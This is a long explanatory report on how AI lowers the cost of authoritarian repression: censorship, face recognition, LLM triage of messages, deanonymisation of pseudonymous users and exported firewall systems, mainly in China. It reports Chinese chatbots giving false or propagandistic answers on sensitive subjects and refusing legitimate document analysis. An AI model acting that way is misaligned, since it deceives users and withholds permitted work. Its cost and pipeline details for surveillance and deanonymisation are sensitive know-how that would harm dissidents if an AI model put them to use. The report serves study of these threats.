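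The researchers measured this by comparing the share of posts removed during sudden bursts of posts on one subject with the share removed at other times. According to a summary by Lantern, an organisation that makes software for getting round censorship, the share removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points when a burst concerned an event with the potential for collective action, and fell slightly when it concerned policy or other news. During the collective action events, the censors removed about 80 per cent of posts, whether they criticised the government or supported it. One such burst followed the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, according to Harvard Magazine's article *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

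Some people doubt that collective action is the censors' main concern. *Dilemma of Criticism* describes a rival view, that the party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Cases like Ai Weiwei's do not settle the question, since arresting a famous critic is embarrassing and might also bring people into the streets. Under either view, the censors chose what to leave up, and Qin and colleagues argue that this choice involved a tradeoff. The government can learn from public complaints what people are angry about, but the complaints also spread protest from one city to another, so it can't get the information without some of the protest.

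*Repression Technology* (2020), by the political scientist Anita Gohdes, compares government killings across Syria during the civil war and sorts them into targeted and indiscriminate ones. Areas with more internet access had more targeted killing, and areas with little access had more indiscriminate violence. Gohdes argues that online activity gives the state intelligence about particular people. Cutting off the internet makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but it also deprives the state of that intelligence. The evidence is a correlation, and the government may have cut connections in places where it already planned indiscriminate attacks. Gohdes used machine learning to classify the records of deaths, but her study does not show that the government used it to choose victims.

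### Why do fewer campaigns succeed?

All of this research measures protests or repression, not whether protesters got what they wanted. The best-known evidence on their success comes from Chenoweth, who has counted nonviolent and violent campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence since 1900. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time after 2010. Smartphones and social media spread during the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the decline.

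But violent campaigns also became less successful. About a quarter have succeeded since 1900, but only 8 per cent after 2010. Armed groups depend much less than street movements on open online organising, so governments may have become harder to remove by any means. Nonviolent campaigns also became smaller. Their average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010, and the decline began in the 2000s, before most people had social media.

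Technology could also lower the success rate without hurting any movement. Suppose that 24 of 40 campaigns succeed in one decade, or 60 per cent. In the next decade, 24 of 40 equally strong campaigns again succeed, but phones also allow 60 weaker movements to start, of which 6 succeed. The success rate is now 30 per cent, although more governments fell and no campaign had a worse chance than before. These numbers are invented, but Chenoweth did find that nonviolent campaigns were more common than ever in the 2010s, and an influx of weaker movements would also reduce the average size of campaigns.

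Nobody can say how much of the fall is due to technology, because there are no comparable countries without phones and social media. Chenoweth attributes the fall to cleverer governments and changes in the movements themselves. Digital tools are part of both, along with many other things.

### How the early advantage faded

When people moved their conversations online, the state could read them. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (Cebul and Pinckney, 2021) contrasts this with the churches where East Germans met in the 1980s and the market associations that helped to organise Iran's revolution, where people could talk without the state listening. Governments learned to watch social media for early warning of protests. When officials in Chengdu saw people organising a Saturday demonstration online, they responded without using AI or arresting anyone, by extending the working week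 through the weekend. Stopping a protest early also spares the government the pictures of violence that turn the public, and sometimes its own forces, against it.

Organisers adapted too. Molly Roberts, one of the researchers behind the censorship study, described the contest as a cat-and-mouse game in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, a conversation with her colleague Jennifer Pan and the political scientist Rory Truex. Pan thinks social media helped people coordinate but did not lead to democracy.

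Part of the reason may be that social media made it easy to gather a crowd without first building an organisation. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that earlier movements learned to make decisions together during the slow work of preparing a march. A movement that skips this preparation can fill a square in days and then be unable to agree on what to do when the government responds. Chenoweth adds that recent campaigns have relied too much on marches and neglected strikes and other ways of putting pressure on a government. Solidarity's members, by contrast, could put pressure on Poland's government by going on strike.

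Online tools can also support longer-lasting groups. In 2016, Walmart employees in China who feared that new working hours would leave them worse off held a series of protests. According to China Labour Bulletin's *The proliferation of online organising tools used by China's workers*, worker representatives set up an online forum to share what had worked and give legal advice.

Governments also gained control of the platforms. China blocked Twitter and Facebook and made domestic companies responsible for what their users posted, so the companies hired censors. People can get round the blocks, but Cebul and Pinckney cite estimates that only 3 to 15 per cent of Chinese internet users do. In Russia, Pavel Durov, the head of the social network VK, said in April 2014 that he had refused the security service's demand for data on people who ran VK groups for Ukraine's protest movement. He lost his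 job the same month.

### Where the comparison with AI may fail

Activists had the kind of head start with social media that Dragu and Lupu describe, but governments may have it with AI. Chenoweth notes that governments and companies have adopted AI tools quickly while movements have been slow, partly because many activists do not know how these tools could help them.

AI also removes a limit that protected people online. Social media produced far more messages than government staff could read, so censors took time to delete posts. Qin and colleagues cite research on Weibo posts deleted after publication, which found that censors removed 30 per cent of them within half an hour and 90 per cent within a day. They estimate that by the time a post disappeared, about a third of the people who would have reposted it had already done so. Software that detected such posts as soon as people wrote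 them could reduce that third to almost nothing.

Using AI to read faster would make less difference to the angry posts that spread protest between Chinese cities, because the censors had chosen to leave them up. But a government might reconsider that choice if it could use AI to learn what people were angry about from private messages, complaints to officials or camera footage, because it would then have less reason to tolerate public criticism.

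VK became useful to protesters because so many other people were on it, and it mattered less in cities where users were split between two networks. A chatbot can help a single organiser even if nobody else in town has one. But it can't show her how many of her neighbours are willing to march, and she still has to distribute the leaflets it writes through channels that the state may control. Roberts and Pan also see a risk in chatbots because a few companies that a government can pressure now supply answers that people once looked for across many sites.

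## Which parts of repression does AI make cheaper?

Clerks, censors and detectives used to do most detection, identification and censorship by hand. Software now does much of the reading and matching, but people still make nearly all arrests.

The fullest evidence comes from China. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) drew on procurement documents, police announcements, company filings and job advertisements. They warn that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, and they did not check each claim in detail. A tender shows that a police bureau wanted to buy a system, but not that the system works.

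### Reading messages

The first tools that helped officers read messages searched for banned words. A word list flags "protest" in a post about a film but misses "let's all go for a walk on Saturday". An LLM can process the whole message and answer a question about it, such as whether the writer is proposing that people gather, and where. It can then score the message, translate it, and group it with others about the same plan. This sorting, called triage, lets an officer start with the most urgent messages.

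By a rough calculation, an LLM might cut the cost of reviewing a million messages from about 11,000 dollars to about 140. Chinese companies most often offer online content reviewers between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month, or about 420 to 840 dollars, according to Ryan and colleagues. Suppose a reviewer earns 630 dollars, works 160 hours a month and spends ten seconds on each message. She reads 57,600 messages a month at about 1.1 cents each. Now suppose an LLM costs ten cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that it processes) and each message, with the instructions, takes 300 tokens. The model reads a million messages for 30 dollars. If it flags one message in a hundred for the reviewer to check, her time costs another 109 dollars.

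The reading speed, message length and model price are assumptions, but the reviewer remains the main expense under any plausible values. The total cost therefore depends mostly on how many messages the model flags for her to read. If it flags one in ten, the cost rises from about 140 dollars to more than 1,100.

Some of the most direct evidence that people working for the Chinese state want such systems comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts that misuse ChatGPT and publishes some of what their users asked for. In February 2025, it described users who had ChatGPT debug code and write sales pitches for a monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool collected real-time reports on anti-China protests in Western countries and passed them to the Chinese authorities, according to The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025).

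OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two users who asked for help planning surveillance. One wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. The other, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for comparing transport bookings with police records, to give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and "high-risk". In OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's police asked for a system that would scrape the posts of "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, and none on collecting it. The same group also asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and crowd movements in Shanghai, which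 is ordinary work for a police analyst.

Most of these users wanted designs and paperwork, and OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used the tools. But OpenAI can only see activity on its own service. An agency can download an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run, and use it on its own computers without an outside company noticing. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a banned user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams in their province had tried the Chinese LLMs DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, as well as YOLOv8, which finds objects in images. OpenAI could not verify this claim either.

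AI could save the most on censorship in languages that few censors can read. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few for companies to profit from building good LLMs in their languages, so the state pays for the work. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops LLMs in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its stated aims is to build a platform that monitors public opinion in these languages and gives early warning. In 2025 companies were still advertising for censors who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, which suggests that the models could not yet do the job alone.

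All of this works only if the government can get hold of the messages. Tencent, which owns the Chinese messaging app WeChat, can scan messages sent through it. In an end-to-end encrypted app such as Signal, messages can be decrypted only on the phones of the sender and recipients, so the police need to seize or hack a phone, or place an informer in the group.

AI may eventually weaken that protection too. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms or any messaging app, so organisers cannot tell from the statement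 whether their chats are affected. An agency that records encrypted traffic today could read it later if it learned to break the encryption, so moving to the new standards protects only future messages.

### Putting a name to a face

Police used to identify a marcher from a photograph by showing it to informers and witnesses or by looking through files of earlier suspects. Face recognition replaces the manual search through files. The software finds each face in an image, crops it and turns it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network then converts the crop into a vector, a list of often 512 numbers, none of which on its own represents a feature such as nose width or eye colour. Developers train the network on huge numbers of labelled photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people do not.

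A common way to compare two vectors, **a** and **b**, is to calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of **a** × length of **b**)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, and the camera image gave (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). If the police database held Ana as (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and Ben as (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), the image would score 0.98 against Ana and 0.48 against Ben. The software compares the image with everyone in the database and reports the best match if its score is above a threshold the operator has chosen. With a lower threshold, the police find more marchers but also accuse more innocent people.

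An ordinary computer can compare one face with a million stored ones in under a second, since this takes only about 512 million multiplications. An officer who spent two seconds on each photograph would need about 14 working weeks to do the same. Each extra search therefore costs almost nothing, but only after the state has paid for the cameras and collected the photographs. China is estimated to have hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras.

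In 2020, for example, a police system in Hangzhou, a city in eastern China, matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. This account comes from a Ministry of Public Security newspaper, which had no reason to report failures.

Phone tracking may have contributed more than AI to other cases credited to AI. In 2022, after protests against China's Covid-19 lockdowns, police went to protesters' homes and warned them not to protest again. Some of these people had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to a combination of face-recognition cameras, phone trackers and biometric databases, but police probably identified the masked protesters by their phones. A phone company can list the phones that were near a square at a given hour without machine learning, and officers still had to visit each home.

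### Noticing a crowd

Cameras can also help police who do not yet have a suspect. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, asked for software that would monitor gatherings in real time across its 2,300 video sources and raise an alarm. If one officer can watch 20 screens, watching them all would take 115 officers on every shift, so without software nobody watches most of the footage until after something has happened. Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, won the contract. The town did not specify what kind of gathering should set off the alarm, and it also wanted the software to spot badly parked cars.

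Alarms from the town can go up to Pudong's "City Brain", a control centre that follows 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish collection. By 2021 it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. The photograph, the home address and the location of the nearest patrol car are often in different departments' files. Systems like this address that problem, which better cameras alone do not. In 2025 many police bureaus announced that they had added the LLM DeepSeek to their systems. The bureau in Weiyuan, a county in the north-west, said that its version could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features to help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues think these uses of generative AI are at a fairly early stage.

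### Putting a name to an account

An organiser who stays away from cameras may still post under a pseudonym. Identifying such a user used to take a skilled investigator hours, so most pseudonymous users were safe because nobody would go to the trouble. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests how much LLMs reduce that work. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised what each user had written, and the researchers removed names, handles and direct links. They then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web.

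The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise declined to guess, so about 90 per cent of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, or roughly 1.50 to 6 dollars per correct name. The agent relied on the same clues a human investigator would notice, such as a person's work history and interests.

The researchers also built a version that could search very large sets of profiles and let them see which step did the work.

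1. An LLM extracts identifying details from everything an account has posted.
2. The software turns these details into a vector and finds the profiles with the most similar vectors, much as face recognition does.
3. An LLM reasons through the shortlist and picks the likeliest match.
4. The LLM rates its confidence, so that the operator can discard doubtful matches.

The system was set to be right 99 per cent of the time when it gave an answer. With a reasoning step, it linked 45.1 per cent of the Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. Without that step it linked 4.4 per cent, and an older statistical method linked 0.1 per cent.

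People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. On a harder task, matching users across Reddit forums about films, the system found only 2.8 per cent at the same precision. Most of the tests also assumed that the right person was among the candidates, which police cannot count on. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted to protect them. The agent identified 9 of 33 scientists, though the researchers had no answer key and judged the matches themselves.

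An organiser who never mentions her job or town is harder for AI to identify from her posts, though she may have other accounts that do mention them. Chinese police need this technique less on domestic sites, which must check users' identities, than on foreign ones such as X. One user whom OpenAI linked to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT to find out who was funding an X account critical of Beijing, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question.

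### Removing text and images

Weibo's censors often deleted a post only after many people had reposted it. Companies now sell software that checks a post before anyone else sees it. Baidu's Content Censoring Platform estimates how likely a text, picture, recording or live video is to break the rules. Depending on the estimate, the client's website can block the item, slow its spread or send it to a human reviewer. A companion product sorts the doubtful items for reviewers, logs their decisions and uses them to train the model further. Tencent offers similar checks on nicknames and group messages in workplace apps. These descriptions come from the companies selling the products.

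In September 2025 a live microphone picked up China's leader, Xi Jinping, and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". It appeared on his computer but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Nathan Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, presents this as an example of censorship that AI now makes possible. But the message's disappearance does not prove that AI was involved. Another user tried the same phrase with the same result, which a simple list of banned phrases would also produce.

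AI makes more of a difference with pictures. Older filters could recognise copies of a banned photograph or read the words printed on it. A model trained on both images and text can describe a photograph it has never seen, so it can flag a new picture of a rally. Baidu advertises this kind of review for borderline images.

Chatbots that interpret pictures can also censor their own answers. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese and American models on 200 politically sensitive images. Asked in Chinese about a picture of a rally with a "Stop China" slogan, Alibaba's Qwen called it a rally with politically biased content and repeated official talking points. Asked in English, it gave a fairly balanced description and mentioned international concern about Xinjiang. When a chatbot censors itself, censors have no answer to delete, and the work moves to the developer, who must follow a national standard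 before releasing the model. The standard's requirements include a test with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk, and a ban on any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable".

People still make the difficult censorship decisions. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for censorship jobs in 2025. Employers wanted applicants with "political acumen", sensitivity to news and the ability to spot what was about to become popular online. Software handles most posts, while reviewers judge satire, coded language and newly sensitive subjects. Most of the jobs required little more than a degree and basic computer skills. Employers also asked reviewers to report new slang and the system's mistakes so that engineers could improve it, so reviewers are helping to automate their own work.

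Managers who run the teams and the flow of data back to the engineers could expect 10,000 to 20,000 yuan a month. More than 3,000 recruitment companies were supplying censorship staff in 2025, according to Open Technology Fund research cited by Ryan and colleagues. These figures show that companies were still hiring, but not whether a company needed fewer reviewers per million posts than five years earlier, which would be a better measure of what AI saves.

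### Drowning out critics

A government can also bury a message under other posts, which for years it had to pay people to write. An LLM can produce a thousand comments in different styles and languages within minutes. The users in the "Tech and Tariffs" case asked ChatGPT for comments in bulk, in a chatty tone and under a character limit. One user called the accounts that posted the comments a "water army", the Chinese term for commenters who flood a website.

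The law-enforcement user in OpenAI's February 2026 report used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to these progress reports, 300 people worked on the operations in one province, other provinces had equivalent teams, and the teams used thousands of accounts, many of them fake. They posted millions of messages on Chinese sites and tens of thousands on foreign ones. They also published a fake obituary of a dissident, Jie Lijian, and claimed to have filed thousands of complaints against another critic to get X to restrict his account. OpenAI found online activity that matched several of these claims, including the obituary, which spread in August 2023. The user wrote that AI helped with monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but a programme with hundreds of staff had clearly not replaced people with it.

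Few real people seem to have read the posts that OpenAI traced. After ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the operators apparently went ahead without it. Their YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and their most popular picture on the art site Pixiv had 108. By the ChatGPT user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts within days. Across all the operations in its report, OpenAI found that the popularity of the account that posted something mattered more than whether AI had written it, so cheaper writing alone would not have made these campaigns much larger.

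The harassment may have worked better than the propaganda. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up, though three of the accounts the operators targeted were still active in November 2025. Flooding should work better on Chinese sites, where the government can have the platform promote its posts and hide those of its critics. According to Ryan and colleagues, Chinese law requires recommendation systems to favour "positive energy", which in practice means praise for party policies and national achievements.

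### Arrest, trial and prison

AI saves least on the physical work of repression, such as arresting and guarding people, but it can speed up the paperwork. In April 2025 Anhui province introduced a system that helps prosecutors review cases of theft, assault, dangerous driving and traffic accidents. It reportedly cuts the time they spend on each case by 50 to 70 per cent. In Shanghai, a system recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than it recommends has to explain why and get approval.

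Faster paperwork could let courts punish more people after a large march. Trials were hardly an obstacle, since Chinese courts convicted 99.7 per cent of defendants in 2024 and acquitted only 418 people. In prisons, cameras can take the roll-call and track inmates around the building. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou had software that called a psychologist when a prisoner's face supposedly showed anger.

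### Buying the whole system

Few governments have companies like Baidu to build these tools, but others can buy some of them. Fang Binxing, whom many call the father of China's "Great Firewall" of internet controls, founded Geedge Networks in Beijing in 2018. InterSecLab, a research group, worked with journalists and human rights organisations to study about 100,000 leaked Geedge documents. They found that Geedge had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

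Geedge's main product is a device that telecom operators install to inspect, filter or block internet traffic. Software on top of it lets officials look up who is using a virtual private network (VPN), a common way round censorship, and write new blocking rules. Tong and Cai (2025), in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, note that the customers choose what to block while Geedge updates the system from China. Geedge also pools VPN server addresses from all its customers, so once one government discovers a server, the others can block it almost immediately. InterSecLab argues, in Lantern's summary, that governments can now get such a system by signing a contract instead of spending years engineering it.

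Much of this does not use AI. Geedge helped Myanmar's military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp, using deep packet inspection, an older technique that recognises an app's traffic and cuts it off. Geedge's system uses AI to look for unusual patterns in the traffic and score users as suspicious. Analysts then review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity, according to Law's summary of the findings.

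Geedge has tested more ambitious features in Xinjiang since 2022. One maps each person's contacts. Another sends an alert when a chosen person enters an area, changes SIM card or phones abroad, which takes only a simple rule. A third tracks where the members of a monitored group are and picks out unusual gatherings, which is harder because it requires a baseline for what is usual.

Tong and Cai have so far found no direct evidence that a foreign government used Geedge's technology against activists. The leaked documents contain little about prices, so nobody can yet say how much a customer saves by buying the technology instead of building it. The product may also work less well than advertised. Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* quotes researchers who found the code full of makeshift parts, some of them copied from other companies.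 In one case, a database update caused a core program to restart.

### Has the total bill fallen?

China is the natural test case because it has adopted so many of these tools, but nobody has shown that it spends less as a result. Law considers it unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the cost of "stability maintenance", the Chinese term for keeping public order. He cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that this cost 1,331.7 billion yuan (198.5 billion dollars) in 2019, 12 per cent more than the official military budget. The estimate predates by several years the LLMs now used to process posts and case files, and it does not separate political repression from ordinary policing.

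If AI makes each arrest or search cheaper, a government may repress so much more that its total spending rises, so a rising budget would not prove that AI had failed to make repression cheaper. In Dragu and Lupu's worked example, the government spends *t*³/(2(1 + *t*²)²) on repression, as a share of what staying in power is worth to it, where *t* is the level of technology. When *t* doubles from 1 to 2, any given amount of repression costs half as much, but the government represses so much more that its spending rises from 12.5 to 16 per cent of that value. Spending starts to fall only when *t* passes about 1.7.

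Official budgets would not show all of the change anyway, because internet companies pay the reviewers' wages and buy Baidu's software. If AI halved those costs, the companies would keep the saving. The police, meanwhile, would have more alerts to follow up, and would still need an officer for each one they took seriously.

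## How accurate are these systems, and does error limit their use?

An alert is worth an officer's time only if it has a reasonable chance of being right. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that errors limit what AI can do for a dictator. As with face recognition, somebody has to choose a cut-off score above which software that looks for dissidents raises an alert. A low cut-off flags innocent people (false positives), while a high one misses real organisers (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and expect it to persist however much the technology improves.

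### Looking for 100 people in a million

Suppose 100 people in a city of 1,000,000 are organising a protest. The base rate, the share of a population that has the trait a system is meant to detect, is then one in 10,000, a figure that Anastasopoulos and Lian also use. If the system correctly classifies 99 per cent of organisers and 99 per cent of everyone else, it flags 99 organisers and 9,999 other people. Only about 1 per cent of the people it flags are organisers.

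The police could raise the cut-off. The table shows the results, assuming the scores of organisers and of everybody else follow bell curves of equal width.

| Innocent people flagged | Organisers found | Organisers missed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,990 | 100 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 94 | 6 | 9% |
| 100 | 82 | 18 | 45% |
| 10 | 65 | 35 | 87% |

The dilemma is real, since no cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. But the police can avoid a system in which 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If they accept missing 18 organisers instead of one, they flag 100 innocent people instead of 9,999. Whether that trade-off suits them depends on how protests start. If any of the 18 could bring out a crowd alone, like the six instigators in the extended version of Granovetter's riot, missing one is enough for a protest to start. The table also makes the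 system look more accurate than it would be in practice, because real scores rarely follow bell curves at the extremes. The 99 per cent figure is only an illustration, and Anastasopoulos and Lian do not measure the error rate of any real police system.

In China, changing a cut-off can also require a regulatory filing. Since March 2022 the internet regulator has required large platforms whose recommendation systems could sway public opinion to file details of their algorithms and update the filings when the systems change. Major updates can trigger a security review. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten controls at sensitive moments and abruptly loosen them when people get angry, as they did with Covid-19 health codes.

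### Would better computing help?

Better software can lower the error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "no amount of processing power" can change the arithmetic of rare events holds only for a given rate. In the example, half of the alarms would be correct if the system still found 99 organisers but wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000.

The police can also check people more than once. Each check changes the odds that a flagged person is an organiser:

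odds after = odds before × (share of organisers flagged ÷ share of others flagged)

Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are organisers. A check that is 99 per cent accurate on both organisers and everyone else would flag 99 organisers and 9,999 others. A second check, equally accurate on the people already flagged, would leave about 98 organisers and 100 others, and a third would leave about 97 organisers and one other person. Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged person is an organiser by 99. On these numbers, a few cheap checks remove almost all the false positives.

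This works only if the checks are independent, meaning that an innocent person who fails one is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the next. Real checks usually draw on the same phone records and messages, so they make the same mistakes. Any program that analyses contacts will flag a journalist who covers protests, a lawyer who defends dissidents and an organiser's sister. Suppose 500 of the 9,999 innocent people are like this and fail every check. The second check then leaves 595 innocent people and the third leaves 501, so only about 16 per cent of the remaining alarms are right. More checks of the same kind would not clear the 500. Every check may also miss an organiser who leaves her phone at home.

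Further independent evidence usually has to come from a person, such as an informer or an officer who visits the suspect. If each of the 10,098 alarms took an hour to follow up, 63 officers could check them all in a month. Checking the whole city without the system would take a million hours. So a system can save 99 per cent of the work even if 99 per cent of its alarms are false. The workload becomes serious if the system raises thousands of new alarms every day, and Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the speed that made AI attractive to disappear as alerts pile up.

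Reviewers can avoid the backlog by hurrying, but then they add little evidence of their own. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* describes reviewers who monitored the work of frontline censors and checked about 50,000 items a day each, or nearly two a second over an eight-hour shift.

### A known face and an unknown organiser

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for confirming identity when the police already have a suspect. The odds formula shows one reason. If officers think there is an even chance that the man on camera is a particular suspect, a match from a 99 per cent accurate system raises the probability to 99 per cent. For a stranger in the city of a million, an alarm from an equally accurate system raises it only to about 1 per cent. Searching a million stored photographs for one face requires a far more accurate system, because a 1 per cent error rate would produce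 about 10,000 wrong matches.

Developers can build such systems for faces because there is a right answer to learn from: a photograph either shows Ana or it doesn't, and her face changes slowly. Linking a pseudonymous account to its owner also has a right answer, which is partly why Lermen and colleagues' agent was usually right when it named somebody.

Predicting whether a stranger will organise a protest next month is difficult because she may not have decided yet, and her decision may depend on what her neighbours do. The police also have few past organisers to learn from, and they know only about the ones who got caught.

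People also change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If officers treat a certain slang word as a warning sign, organisers stop using it, and a program trained on last month's messages gets worse at judging this month's.

### The authoritarian data problem

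Repression also leaves software with fewer examples to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2026). People who are afraid keep their opinions to themselves, so the posts available for training contain little of the speech that censors most want to catch. Yang therefore expects AI to perform worse where there is more repression.

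Self-censorship seems common in China. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4 per cent of 523 respondents admitted to at least some self-censorship. Their reasons included avoiding deletion, account suspension and a police summons. They were more careful when reposting than when commenting, and news of protests spread between Chinese cities on Weibo through reposts.

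Censorship changes what software learns even from reference works. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares word embeddings trained on the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike with embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The two sets associated ideas such as democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives.

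Yang then ran an experiment on censorship. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) writes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang started with 10 million Weibo posts and a real model that a Chinese social media company used to score political sensitivity. The posts came from the start of the pandemic, before companies had to censor much of the discussion of it, according to *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, a Pluralistic blog post by the writer Cory Doctorow. Yang could therefore treat them as a fairly honest record of opinion.

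1. The company's model marked which of the posts censors would remove.
2. Yang simulated different amounts of self-censorship, as if frightened users had held back or disguised their views.
3. He tested how accurately AI trained on the resulting data could judge what to censor.
4. He simulated a crisis, in which people stop hiding their views, and tested the AI on what they would then write.

Accuracy fell as repression increased, and it was worst in the crisis, when a government most needs to remove posts quickly. Extra data from the same censored source barely helped, because a phrase that nobody dares to write will be missing from a larger dataset too. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter made the AI significantly more accurate, but still much less accurate than it would have been if trained on uncensored posts.

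Yang simulated the self-censorship, so the results depend on how well the simulation matches what frightened people leave out. The company's model also supplied the answers that counted as correct, so the experiment measured how well new software could reproduce that model's judgements, which may differ from a human censor's.

### Can censors get better examples?

Yang's Twitter result suggests that censorship systems could improve by learning from people who can speak freely. He notes the irony that the free world can help an autocrat's AI to censor. Law doubts that this helps much, because coded speech on Weibo often looks nothing like political discussion abroad, and foreign workers would struggle to understand it. He advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly, to avoid giving censors examples of coded language. Repression can also reduce the supply of data from foreign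 platforms. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* cites a study of Twitter users in Hong Kong, who deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and avoided sensitive subjects after a new national security law.

LLMs are a stronger reply because they may need far fewer labelled examples. Early machine learning for censorship needed a large set of local posts that people had labelled as forbidden or allowed. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that language models could learn to recognise a type of text, such as political dissent, from only a few examples. An LLM trained on text from around the world has also already processed a great deal of criticism of governments in many languages, including much of the kind of foreign data that helped in Yang's experiment.

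Someone seems to be building a censor of this kind. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports on a leaked dataset for training an LLM to find sensitive content. The dataset's exact origin is unknown.

Censorship still affects general LLMs. Mia Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that a study in Nature found that Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can influence models' answers about China. But a model that gives flattering answers about the government may still be good at recognising criticism of it. Chinese LLMs also seem to retain facts that their developers train them to suppress. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refused to answer or gave false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but sometimes answered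 correctly.

Refusals may be the bigger difficulty. Roberts told Truex that when she used DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, it sometimes refused to answer or gave wrong answers. A police force that runs its own copy could try to remove this behaviour with further training.

An LLM can still miss a new symbol, as it might have missed the blank sheets of paper at China's 2022 White Paper protests. But officials can add a one-sentence description of the symbol to an LLM's prompt, whereas older software might have needed thousands of labelled posts. The LLM then misses the symbol only until somebody in authority notices it and orders the change. That delay may still matter, since Weibo's effect on the spread of protests was strongest in the first two days.

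Censors can also do without good training data by writing rules, which can take effect immediately. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found more than 60,000 separate rules for censoring search results on eight platforms available in China. Human reviewers still fill many of the gaps in automated censorship. Chinese companies posted more than 1.7 million job advertisements involving some censorship work between 2015 and 2022, according to Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025).

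In one study, *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) directly tested commercial censorship software from a leading Chinese internet company and found a notable gap between its decisions and those of human censors. They argue that its main strength is profiling users and sorting content on a large scale, so it could be useful to the state even when it is wrong about what to delete.

### Officials who distort the data

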